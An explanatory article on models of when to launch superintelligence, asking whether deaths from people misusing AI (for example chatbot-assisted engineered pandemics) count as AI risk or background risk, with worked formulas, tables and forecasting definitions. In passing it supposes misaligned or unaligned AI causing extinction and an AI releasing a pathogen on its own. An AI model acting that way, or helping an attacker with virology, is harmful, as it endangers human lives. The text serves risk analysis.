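# Counting AI-enabled misuse as AI risk or background risk in models of delaying AI

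## What does a delay model weigh, and where does AI-enabled misuse enter?

A delay model compares outcomes when advanced AI arrives sooner with outcomes when it arrives later. The AI is usually superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Launching it before anyone knows how to control it could cause human extinction, and extra years of safety research should make that less likely. But a nuclear war or a pandemic could strike during the delay, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might have prevented it. The analyst quantifies each danger and looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best overall chance.

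AI-enabled misuse, or deliberate harm by people using AI as a tool, is hard to place in such a calculation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They name this danger separately from superintelligence, which it does not require.

Suppose governments agree to pause all work on AI stronger than the chatbots already on sale. Three years into the pause, someone who wants to start an epidemic uses one of those chatbots to solve laboratory problems, and many people die. One analyst might count the deaths as a risk from AI, since the attack would have failed without it. Another might count them as a risk of waiting, since superintelligence played no part in the attack and might have contained the outbreak. Both have the facts right, but their choices move the recommended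 launch date in opposite directions, because a higher risk from launching superintelligence is a reason to wait longer and a higher risk during the wait is a reason to launch earlier.

### Hazard, survival and the two kinds of risk

The basic quantity in these models is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but their sum is not a probability, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast developers should advance AI when they might lose control of it, gives an example with monthly figures. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

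The probability of surviving to a given date is thus the exponential of minus the accumulated hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard at each moment as δ and derive survival from it. In any short interval, the survival probability S shrinks by the fraction δ per unit of time:

dS/dt = −δS

If δ stays constant, the solution is S(t) = exp(−δt). At a hazard of 0.1% a year, civilisation has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. With any constant hazard, however small, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time.

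Delay models divide danger into two kinds of risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody deflects them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020).

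Applied to superintelligence, the distinction gives a delay model its two main inputs, background risk and launch risk. Background risk is the hazard that the analyst assigns to the waiting period, apart from the launch. Launch risk is the one-off probability that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is always a reason to hurry, while launch risk is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the launch safer. Most people who favour a delay expect safety research to make it safer.

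### Binder's rule

In 2021 Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off. Binder assumes that humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its makers intend, humanity is permanently safe and achieves its full potential. Otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the probability of the good outcome, so the model gives no weight to deaths from ordinary causes along the way. An epidemic that killed a million people would matter only as evidence that a far worse one was possible.

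Let r(t) be the launch risk at time t. To reach the good ending, humanity must survive the background hazard until t, and then the launch must succeed. The probability of both is

V(t) = exp(−δt) × (1 − r(t))

Whether to wait a little longer depends on whether V is still rising, so the next step is to differentiate it. Writing r′ for the yearly change in launch risk, which is negative while safety improves:

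dV/dt = exp(−δt) × [−r′ − δ(1 − r)]

The exponential is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether waiting is worthwhile. The first term, −r′, is the gain from waiting, the amount by which launch risk falls in a year. The second term, δ(1 − r), is the loss from waiting, the background hazard multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. The hazard is multiplied by that chance because a catastrophe during the wait loses nothing if the launch would have killed everyone anyway. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss.

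To get a usable rule, Binder lets launch risk fall at a constant proportional rate λ from its starting value r₀, so that r(t) = r₀ exp(−λt). The yearly gain is then λr, and waiting pays while

λr > δ(1 − r)

Moving the terms in r to one side gives r(δ + λ) > δ, and therefore

r > δ/(δ + λ)

Humanity should wait until launch risk has fallen to δ/(δ + λ) and then launch. Setting r₀ exp(−λt) equal to that threshold gives the length of the wait:

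t = (1/λ) × ln[r₀(δ + λ)/δ]

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes the best launch date as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, δ. This matches the algebra only if "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r. The rate at which the risk itself shrinks, λ, can still be far above δ when launching becomes the better choice.

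Binder illustrates the rule with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If launch risk starts at 20%, it takes about 30 years to fall that far. Humanity faces a risk of about 3% from background threats during those years and then 1% at launch, which leaves a 96% chance of the good ending, compared with 80% if it launched at once.

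Two conclusions hold however launch risk changes over time. If the background hazard never drops below some positive floor, a launch with any chance of success is eventually the right choice, because waiting forever means certain extinction. Waiting is always better in a year when launch risk falls by more percentage points than the background hazard, because the risk added by waiting, δ(1 − r), can never exceed δ. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses this simpler comparison. Its author guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that each year of research removes about one percentage point. On those guesses, hurrying makes sense only if the other threats add more than about 1% a year.

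### How much depends on the background hazard

The wait that Binder's rule prescribes is very sensitive to δ. Only the background hazard varies in the table; the starting launch risk is fixed at 20% and its rate of decline at 10% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
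| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | none |

Over most of this range, a tenfold rise in the hazard shortens the wait by 22 or 23 years. The starting launch risk matters much less, since doubling it to 40% adds about seven years. Halving the pace of safety research to 5% a year has a larger effect, lengthening the wait from 30 years to 46. But plausible values of δ differ by factors of ten or a hundred, depending on what the analyst includes, and few people's estimates of the other two inputs vary so widely.

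Natural threats contribute almost nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the extinction hazard from natural threats is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural disasters and how long other mammal species have survived. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses figures from Ord's book to estimate a combined risk of about 0.003% a year from natural threats, nuclear war and environmental damage. The top row of the table uses this figure and gives a wait of 65 years.

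Ord's larger estimates are for future technologies. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, and adds comparable figures for other and unforeseen man-made dangers. The 2022 paper combines these into about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year, close to the value Binder chose, and using that rate shortens the wait from 65 years to about 31. Engineered pandemics are the only specific threat in that sum, and a chatbot with a good knowledge of virology would make that threat worse. A large part of the reduction in the wait therefore comes from a risk that AI itself may be raising.

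The right value of δ also depends on who is deciding. A government can perish in a war that humanity survives, so a government concerned mainly with its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity does and, by the same rule, should accept a riskier launch. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could reduce launch risk enough for such a government to launch, even though humanity would be better off waiting for the risk to fall further.

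### Why misuse fits neither input

Binder says superintelligence could help to defend against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and "other malicious AI systems". The last item counts some of the danger from AI as background risk. The phrase fits a system with harmful aims of its own better than a person with a chatbot, but the reasoning covers both, since either could strike before the launch and an aligned superintelligence could presumably stop either. On this reading, the epidemic during the pause is a background event, and the chance of another like it is a reason to end the pause sooner.

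Another of Binder's examples supports the opposite classification. To show that the trade-off is not unique to AI, Binder mentions biological research that might permanently lower the risk from biology but raise it briefly first. That temporary rise is a transition risk, taken on to reach a safer state. A rise in attacks on the way to superintelligence follows the same pattern, so by analogy it would count as part of the risk of launching.

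Neither category fits well, because the AI that helps the attacker is not the AI whose launch the model times. It is intermediate AI, meaning AI that is strong enough to help attackers but not strong enough, or not deployed widely enough, to protect the world from them. The chatbot in the example is intermediate AI, but it might have posed little danger if developers had already deployed a stronger system to screen for new outbreaks. The term therefore refers to the period before such protection is in place, as well as to the AI itself.

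Misuse of intermediate AI resembles a state risk in that it accrues for as long as attackers have the tools and the world lacks the defence, so two years of exposure are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas humanity runs launch risk once, on the launch date. Postponing the launch of superintelligence postpones launch risk, but not an attack by someone who already has a capable chatbot. Research that lowers launch risk may not lower misuse risk either, because a technique that keeps a superintelligence faithful to its makers' intentions may be of no use against a person who intends harm. If an analyst includes misuse in r, the model therefore shows misuse risk shrinking by 10% a year during the wait, only because it is in the wrong term.

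Putting misuse in δ raises a different problem, because the derivation above holds δ fixed while the launch date moves. That assumption is right for asteroids, which come at the same rate regardless of AI progress, but doubtful for misuse, because the research that leads to superintelligence also produces the intermediate models that people can misuse. If governments delay superintelligence by slowing all AI development, the chatbots on sale in each of the following years may be weaker than they would have been, and the hazard in those years may be lower. The derivative then needs another term for the change in hazard over the whole waiting period, and Binder's threshold no longer marks the best date. If governments instead let AI development continue and delay only the final deployment, the extra term disappears, and misuse can be included in δ like any other threat.

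The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the state and step distinction to successive AI models, with loss of control as the catastrophe. Having a model of a given capability in the world carries a state hazard, and training a stronger one carries a step hazard. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Similarly for misuse, a pause that begins after the dangerous chatbot is on sale leaves the attacker with the tool and prolongs the time without a superintelligence to counter it. Starting the pause a year before developers train that chatbot could deny the attacker the tool for as long as the pause holds.

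Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through gradual deployment with no single launch date, in which case an attack could fall partly before the launch and partly after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who make hazard depend on the level of technology, point out that a world in which many people can engineer pathogens may also detect new diseases quickly and develop vaccines against them. The figure an analyst enters for misuse is therefore the attacks that intermediate AI makes possible minus those it helps prevent.

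## Where do published delay models count AI-enabled misuse?

Published models count AI-enabled misuse under different risks, usually without discussing the choice. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper treats AI-assisted attacks as a danger of waiting, which shortens the recommended pause. The economist Charles Jones treats them as a danger of AI, which strengthens the case for spending on safety and perhaps for slowing down. Other models, including an earlier one by Jones, leave misuse out, so a reader who wants to include it must choose where to count it.

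### Misuse as a danger of waiting

Binder's model counts only extinction. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting view) and looks for the launch date that gives them the longest lives. Deaths from old age and from pandemics therefore both count against delay, because a superintelligence that cured ageing might have prevented them. Bostrom uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" without sharply distinguishing them.

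The result depends on two mortality rates. The rate before launch, m₀, is 1/40 or 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. The rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If the only choice were to launch now or never, a launch would raise life expectancy even with up to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch.

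If launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate λ, as in Binder's model, the best moment to launch comes when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

This is almost Binder's threshold, δ/(δ + λ), with ordinary mortality in place of the extinction hazard. The small correction m₁ appears because Bostrom gives some value to the years people live before the launch.

In the basic model, m₀ is constant, so misuse has no separate role. Bostrom later divides time into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a deployable AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. Safety improves fastest early in Phase 2, because researchers can then study the actual system.

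Bostrom then lets mortality change at the start of Phase 2, and he includes AI-enabled misuse among the possible causes. Specialised AI systems could, for example, enable swarms of autonomous drones or give more people the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons. AI could also lower mortality through better medicine, but new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. Bostrom concludes that a sudden change in mortality would more likely be an increase, and that this is a reason to keep the pause short.

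Bostrom calculates the best pause for several schedules of safety progress. In the schedule below, Phase 2 starts immediately. Launch risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

| Launch risk at the start | Best pause if mortality falls to 1/1,400 | Best pause if mortality stays at 1/40 | Best pause if mortality rises to 1/20 |
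|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 18.0 years | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 24.7 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% | 26.4 years | 6.3 years | 5.6 years |

Doubling mortality shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 2.6 when launch risk starts at 80%, but makes no difference when it starts at 50%. In this schedule, safety progress slows abruptly after 1.3 years and again after 6.3 years, so each of those dates remains the best time to launch over a wide range of mortality rates. Higher mortality has a large effect only when it moves the best date from one of these points towards the other. In another of Bostrom's schedules, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 95% in that schedule, doubling mortality cuts the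 pause from 5.0 years to 1.3.

Bostrom calls the overall effect of the doubling fairly modest and notes that a larger rise would matter more. But if misuse has to account for all of the doubling, it must cause roughly 200 million more deaths a year on average, since the increase is 2.5 percentage points a year in a world of about 8.2 billion people. Any smaller estimate of misuse would shorten these pauses by less.

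The equations also leave out some misuse that the paper's text covers. Mortality stays at 2.5% throughout Phase 1, however capable chatbots become, so an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help several years before AGI has no effect on the result. Bostrom's argument for short waits extends to any "near-AGI capability that starts having dangerous applications", which could appear well before Phase 2. A slowdown in Phase 1 also can't reduce the danger from misuse in this model, because mortality rises by the same amount whenever Phase 2 begins.

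Bostrom discusses existing AI most explicitly in a list of ways a pause could do harm. One is that it would prolong the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped reduce. The same item mentions risks unrelated to AI. Both count in the argument as dangers of waiting, whether or not AI causes them.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom separates AI risk from background risk differently. In the introduction, he attributes the expected rise in risk without superintelligence to "powerful technologies other than AI", and lists risks from AI itself as a downside of building superintelligence. In the conclusion, he defines the probability of doom as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Read literally, that would include a plague that someone designed with a chatbot, if it killed everyone. But the equations apply this probability only on the launch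 date, so misuse before then fits only in m₀.

### Misuse as a danger of AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts misuse on the other side. The paper is about money rather than launch dates. It assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it less dangerous. After a period of about ten years, humanity either survives or goes extinct. A person who spends x on reducing the risk chooses the amount that maximises

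u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption during the first period, V is the value of life afterwards, and β is a discount factor that makes later life count for less. The term δ(x) is the one-off probability that AI causes extinction, rather than a yearly hazard. Spending more leaves less to consume now but makes the person more likely to live to enjoy V.

Jones names both malicious use and superintelligence itself as sources of catastrophic risk from AI. In the paper's example, a data centre full of AI biochemists of Nobel Prize calibre could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. In slides for a talk in August 2025, Jones lists two versions of existential risk, "bad actors" and "alien intelligence". A bad actor might use a future chatbot to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Jones compares this with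 nuclear weapons, which are manageable because so few people have them.

Jones allows for other existential risks through β, and the slides give nuclear war and asteroid impacts as examples. So whether a catastrophe counts toward δ or β depends on its cause. A pandemic belongs in δ if the attacker needed AI to create the virus, and in β if the virus arose naturally or a laboratory made it without AI.

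This treatment also appears after the working paper. Jones later published the study as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press). Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports the same two worst cases, one of which is an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands.

The choice between δ and β has a large effect on the recommended spending. In Jones's main example, δ is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income each year for ten years. If δ is only 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. So if half of the original 1% came from misuse, moving that half into β would nearly halve the recommended spending, while β would fall only from about 0.904 to 0.900. This happens because spending can reduce δ but not β, and the small change in β makes the future only slightly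 less worth protecting.

Misuse could also strengthen the case for delay in this framework. The possible uses of the money listed in the slides include slowing down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. If slowing down makes attacks less likely, a higher estimate of misuse is a reason to do so, whereas in Bostrom's model it is a reason to launch sooner.

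Jones does not test whether slowing down AI would work against attackers. The model uses a single estimate of how well spending reduces δ as a whole, in which spending the equivalent of one year's national income lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The same estimate applies to a terrorist with a chatbot and a superintelligence that escapes control, though the two may need different remedies. Adding misuse to δ raises the recommended spending only to the extent that the money reduces misuse.

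### Models with no stated place for misuse

Two years earlier, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The paper, published in a journal in 2024, describes the danger as a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human values and does not mention people who use AI to attack others.

In its simpler model, society can use an advanced AI for as long as it likes. The AI raises consumption by a proportion g each year but has a yearly probability δ of ending humanity. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as

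δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of one person's yearly consumption. In the United States v is about six. It rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption, so at some point the risk stops being worthwhile.

Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%. If the benefit of consumption grows with its logarithm, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, as many economists assume, it should use the AI for only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

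A reader could add misuse to either δ or the discount rate in this model. Adding an illustrative misuse hazard of 0.4 percentage points a year to δ shortens the 40 years to about 11 and the 4.5 years to about 1.5. Adding it to the discount rate changes nothing, because Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the discount rate cancels out.

Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model in an EA Forum post, *“The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk”*, and suggests reading the discount rate as the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI. A 1% chance of extinction each year reduces the expected value of next year's welfare by 1%, as a 1% discount rate does. Taken literally, "sources other than AI" excludes AI-enabled misuse. But δ doesn't cover all misuse either, because it is the risk while society is running the advanced AI. It omits, for example,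 an attack made with an older chatbot during a pause, when the advanced AI is switched off.

The gap matters because Houlden's main addition to the model is a pause. In one version, each year of pause lowers δ by about 10%, so a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. During the pause, the economy grows by 2% a year, more slowly than it would with the AI. Where a pause is worthwhile, a lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer, so adding misuse to the discount rate would shorten it. Putting misuse in δ would make the misuse risk shrink during the pause, the same error as including it in Binder's launch risk. Houlden found an error in the code for the best pauses in August 2025, and the corrected code gives a pause in some cases where the original gave none, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the original lengths.

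Jones also has a more detailed model, in which misuse could be counted in the ordinary death rate. Society decides once whether to adopt the advanced AI, and δ becomes a one-off risk at adoption. In one case, the AI raises growth to 10% a year and cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5%. With the same fast-fading benefit of consumption, society should adopt it if the one-off risk is below 29%. Without the fall in mortality, the limit would be 4.9%. The difference is so large because lower mortality offsets extinction risk directly, while extra consumption soon loses its value.

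The limit changes sharply when the same 0.4 points of misuse go into mortality:

- If attacks become possible only when society adopts the AI, mortality falls to 0.9% instead of 0.5%, and the limit drops from 29% to about 10%.
- If attackers already have the tools and the new AI would stop them, mortality without adoption is 1.4%, and the limit rises to about 41%.

The two cases have the same number of attacks and differ in whether the AI under consideration enables or prevents them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a single hazard for every source of catastrophe, so they don't have to choose between AI risk and background risk.

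Informal calculations can omit misuse entirely. One from an online debate about pausing AI assumes a 2% chance that AI destroys humanity, which a ten-year pause would halve. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On these assumptions, the pause would cause more expected deaths among people alive today than it would prevent.

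Neither side of this comparison includes an attack. At 0.4 points a year, misuse would add up to about four points over ten years. Counted as a danger of waiting, it would raise the harm from the pause from 8% to about 12%. If the pause prevented the attacks instead, its benefit would rise from one point to about five. The pause would lose either way because deaths from ageing dominate the sum. *Guys I might be an e acc*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar comparison that comes out only barely against a pause, and notes that small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. With a margin that narrow, the result could depend on where misuse is counted.

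### Why the same hazard matters more in some models

Adding 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk raises Bostrom's ordinary mortality only from 2.5% to 2.9%, but it raises an extinction hazard of 0.1% fivefold, to 0.5%. The table shows how this changes how long it is best to wait before launch, if launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. It uses Bostrom's simplest model, which has no phases or discounting, and the rule from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

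| Model | Yearly hazard without misuse | Yearly hazard with misuse | Wait without misuse | Wait with misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, counting the lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 2.9% | 9.5 years | 8.2 years |
| Binder, counting only extinction | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39 years | 24 years |

Misuse shortens the wait by a little over a year in Bostrom's model and by almost 16 years in Binder's. An analyst who counts ordinary deaths already has a strong reason to hurry, so misuse adds little. Someone who cares only about extinction has few other reasons to hurry, so misuse can become the main one.

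The online calculation about a ten-year pause changes in the same way. If only extinction matters, the 680 million ordinary deaths no longer count, and the pause looks worthwhile because it lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. But a background hazard of 0.4% a year from attacks that would kill everyone adds about four points of extinction risk over the decade, which makes the pause a mistake again.

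The contrast between the models is somewhat exaggerated for short delays. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The model's annual death rate of 2.5% is much higher because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are decades from old age. An extra 0.4 percentage points during a pause of a year or two would therefore increase deaths by about half, rather than the sixth that the model implies. Over several decades, the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, and 2.5% would become more realistic.

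Many people care about humanity's survival as well as about those now alive, and even modest concern for future generations can change Bostrom's results. When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, he said he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but had set it aside. One commenter modified the simplest model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is less than four months. The wait rises to nearly 11 years under the commenter's assumption. Binder's rule gives about 30 years with the same launch risk figures.

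The two kinds of model also need different estimates of misuse. In Bostrom's model, 0.4 percentage points a year means an average of about 33 million deaths a year. That average could come from a 0.4% yearly chance of an attack that killed everyone or a 4% yearly chance of one that killed a tenth of humanity. Jones also treats these two risks as equivalent, because they give each person the same chance of dying, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. In Binder's model, the attack that killed a tenth of humanity would add nothing to δ unless it left the survivors unable to recover. The person-affecting models are less sensitive to a given extinction hazard, but they include many attacks that an extinction-only model leaves out.

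## What happens when the risk is counted twice or left out?

Few analysts estimate every input to a delay model themselves. They may take their estimate of AI risk from one survey and their estimate of pandemic risk from another. A biological attack that a terrorist planned with a chatbot could be included in both estimates or in neither, so the analyst could unintentionally count it twice or leave it out.

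### Why shares of blame need not add up

In a study described in the next section, experts estimated that the risk of a deadly man-made epidemic is 1.5% a year if attackers have capable AI and 0.3% if they don't. If these estimates are right, taking AI away would remove 1.2 percentage points of risk. Taking biotechnology away would remove all 1.5, because nobody could then make the pathogen. Attributing 1.2 points to AI and 1.5 to biotechnology gives a total of 2.7 points, which is more than the 1.5 points of risk that exist.

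Both figures are correct. Attackers who could succeed without AI account for 0.3 points, and attackers who need both AI and biotechnology account for the other 1.2. Removing either technology would eliminate those 1.2 points, so each technology's share includes them.

Epidemiologists often deal with diseases that have several causes. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described disease as the result of a sufficient cause, a set of conditions that together make it inevitable. Each condition is a component cause, and if any component is missing, that set produces no disease. A standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein. Untreated children suffer brain damage, but a special diet prevents it. Because the damage requires both the gene and an ordinary diet, 100% of it is due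 to each, and the shares add up to 200%.

The epidemic has at least two sufficient causes. One consists of a trained biologist who wants to kill, a laboratory and the right materials. The other replaces the biologist with an untrained attacker and a chatbot that makes up for the missing training. Biotechnology is a component of both causes, but AI only of the second. If the attacker also needs a supplier who sells synthetic DNA without checking the order, the supplier's carelessness has its own share. The sum of the shares has no upper limit, because every further component adds to it.

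Epidemiologists call the share of cases that would disappear without a given cause its attributable fraction. For AI in this example it is

(1.5 − 0.3)/1.5 = 80%

For biotechnology the share is 100%. The 80% is a net figure, which can hide some of AI's effect. If AI also helped the authorities stop a third of the attacks that would have happened without it, only 0.2 of the original 0.3 points would remain. The other 1.3 points, or 87% of the total, would come from attacks that needed AI. Removing AI would still lower the risk by only 1.2 points.

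Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" someone's conduct. Clausen's *Change of Course*, a law firm's commentary on a Massachusetts ruling, explains that one injury can have many "but for" causes. Even if one person's conduct was necessary for the harm, another's may have been necessary too.

An analyst can make the shares add up by removing the causes in a fixed order. If AI is removed first, it accounts for 1.2 points and biotechnology for the remaining 0.3. If biotechnology is removed first, it accounts for all 1.5 points and AI for none. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 points for AI and 0.9 for biotechnology, but removing AI would still reduce the risk by 1.2 points, so shares of this kind don't show the effect of a policy on AI.

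Ord has a separate term in *The Precipice* for causes that work through other dangers. An existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and a risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely without necessarily being one itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could lead countries to build and use much worse weapons. Ord measures a risk factor f by how far the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be:

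contribution of f = P(catastrophe | f at its expected level) − P(catastrophe | f at its minimum)

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Great-power war therefore contributes about 1.7 percentage points. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other specific dangers already include this risk, so adding it to the total would count it twice.

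A chatbot that helps terrorists fits this definition well, because it kills nobody by itself but makes an engineered pandemic more likely. In the example above, its contribution by Ord's formula is 1.2 points. That number is useful for deciding what to do about chatbots, but adding it to an estimate of pandemic risk that already allows for them would count the same risk twice.

### How forecasters define a catastrophe caused by AI

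Two borrowed figures may overlap, depending on how the people who collected them defined each cause. These definitions differ more than a reader would expect from the headline numbers.

One frequent source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over a year or two. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the tournament's definitions. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. It was "due to AI" if AI was the direct or proximate cause, including cases where the event would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before.

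An AI-assisted pandemic can pass this test. If an untrained attacker could not have made the virus without a chatbot, AI was substantially involved and the pandemic would have been very unlikely without it. The tournament also had separate questions on genetically engineered pathogens, so if the attacker altered the virus, the same pandemic would count under both AI risk and biological risk.

Because of the test's limits, some attacks count only as biological risk. A trained biologist who used a chatbot to save a few months would probably have succeeded anyway. If an attacker designed a virus with AI's help and stored it for two years before releasing it, AI's involvement would fall outside the one-year limit. "Extremely unlikely" is also hard to apply to an attacker whose chance of success was 5% with the chatbot and 1% without it, because AI raised the chance fivefold but success was unlikely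 either way.

The tournament also had narrower questions about biological attacks, which left a different kind of gap. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, found that experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens in general. But the two groups' estimates were fairly similar for particular routes, such as a laboratory leak or an attack by a state or a terrorist group. One possible explanation is that some experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, a group of individuals or an organisation. This clearly includes a terrorist using a chatbot, but Williams suggests it might not include an AI.

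The forecasting website Metaculus divides the risks differently. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has users suppose that a global catastrophe has happened and estimate the chance that it was "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A chatbot that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, although its developer might say that its safeguards failed. An AI-assisted engineered pandemic plainly belongs under a companion question about catastrophes due to "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms", but forecasters who read "failure-mode" broadly might count it under the AI question too.

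An attack with a natural virus is harder to place in this series. If a chatbot helped someone obtain and release an unmodified pathogen, the pandemic would not be natural, the organism would not be bioengineered, and the AI would have worked as designed. Forecasters who read the wording strictly might put this attack in the series' category for other risks. The same could happen to a catastrophic cyberattack by people using AI, since the series has no category for cyberattacks.

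Ord's table lists the chance of an existential catastrophe by route, including 1 in 30 via "engineered pandemics" and 1 in 10 via "unaligned artificial intelligence". A chatbot that obeys a terrorist is not pursuing its own aims, so a pandemic it helps cause counts as an engineered pandemic. If an AI made the pathogen in pursuit of its own aims, the same number of deaths would count under unaligned AI.

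In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to make forecasts over several time spans. For the next thousand years, the researchers separated extinction caused intentionally by AI, extinction caused unintentionally by AI and extinction through misuse. They worded the outcomes to be mutually exclusive, so a plague that someone made with a chatbot would count once, as misuse, if it killed everyone. A less deadly plague has no obvious place, because the category for the loss of half the population covers only misaligned AI. An AI-assisted attack that killed half of humanity would count only if the survivors' well-being then fell low enough to meet the definition of another outcome.

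The answer to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* depends on whether reputable sources find it highly likely that human bioengineering caused such an event, with genetic sequencing as part of the evidence. An AI-assisted attack with an engineered virus would therefore count as biological risk, whatever AI contributed. A virus's genome may show that someone altered it, but it is unlikely to show whether that person used a chatbot. This makes any definition that depends on AI's role hard to apply in practice, because investigators might never learn what that role was.

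| Source | Does an AI-assisted pandemic count as AI risk? | Does it count as biological risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Yes, if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI | Yes |
| Metaculus | Probably not, unless misuse is a "failure-mode" | Yes, if the attacker used biotechnology |
| Ord's table | No, unless the AI was unaligned | Yes |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Yes, as misuse, if it causes extinction | No biological category |
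| RAND Forecasting Initiative | No AI category | Yes, if the evidence points to bioengineering |

Everyday estimates of the danger from AI are even vaguer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom) as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Either meaning could cover an AI-assisted plague, so someone who uses a p(doom) as the launch risk in a model may be including misuse that would happen years before the launch.

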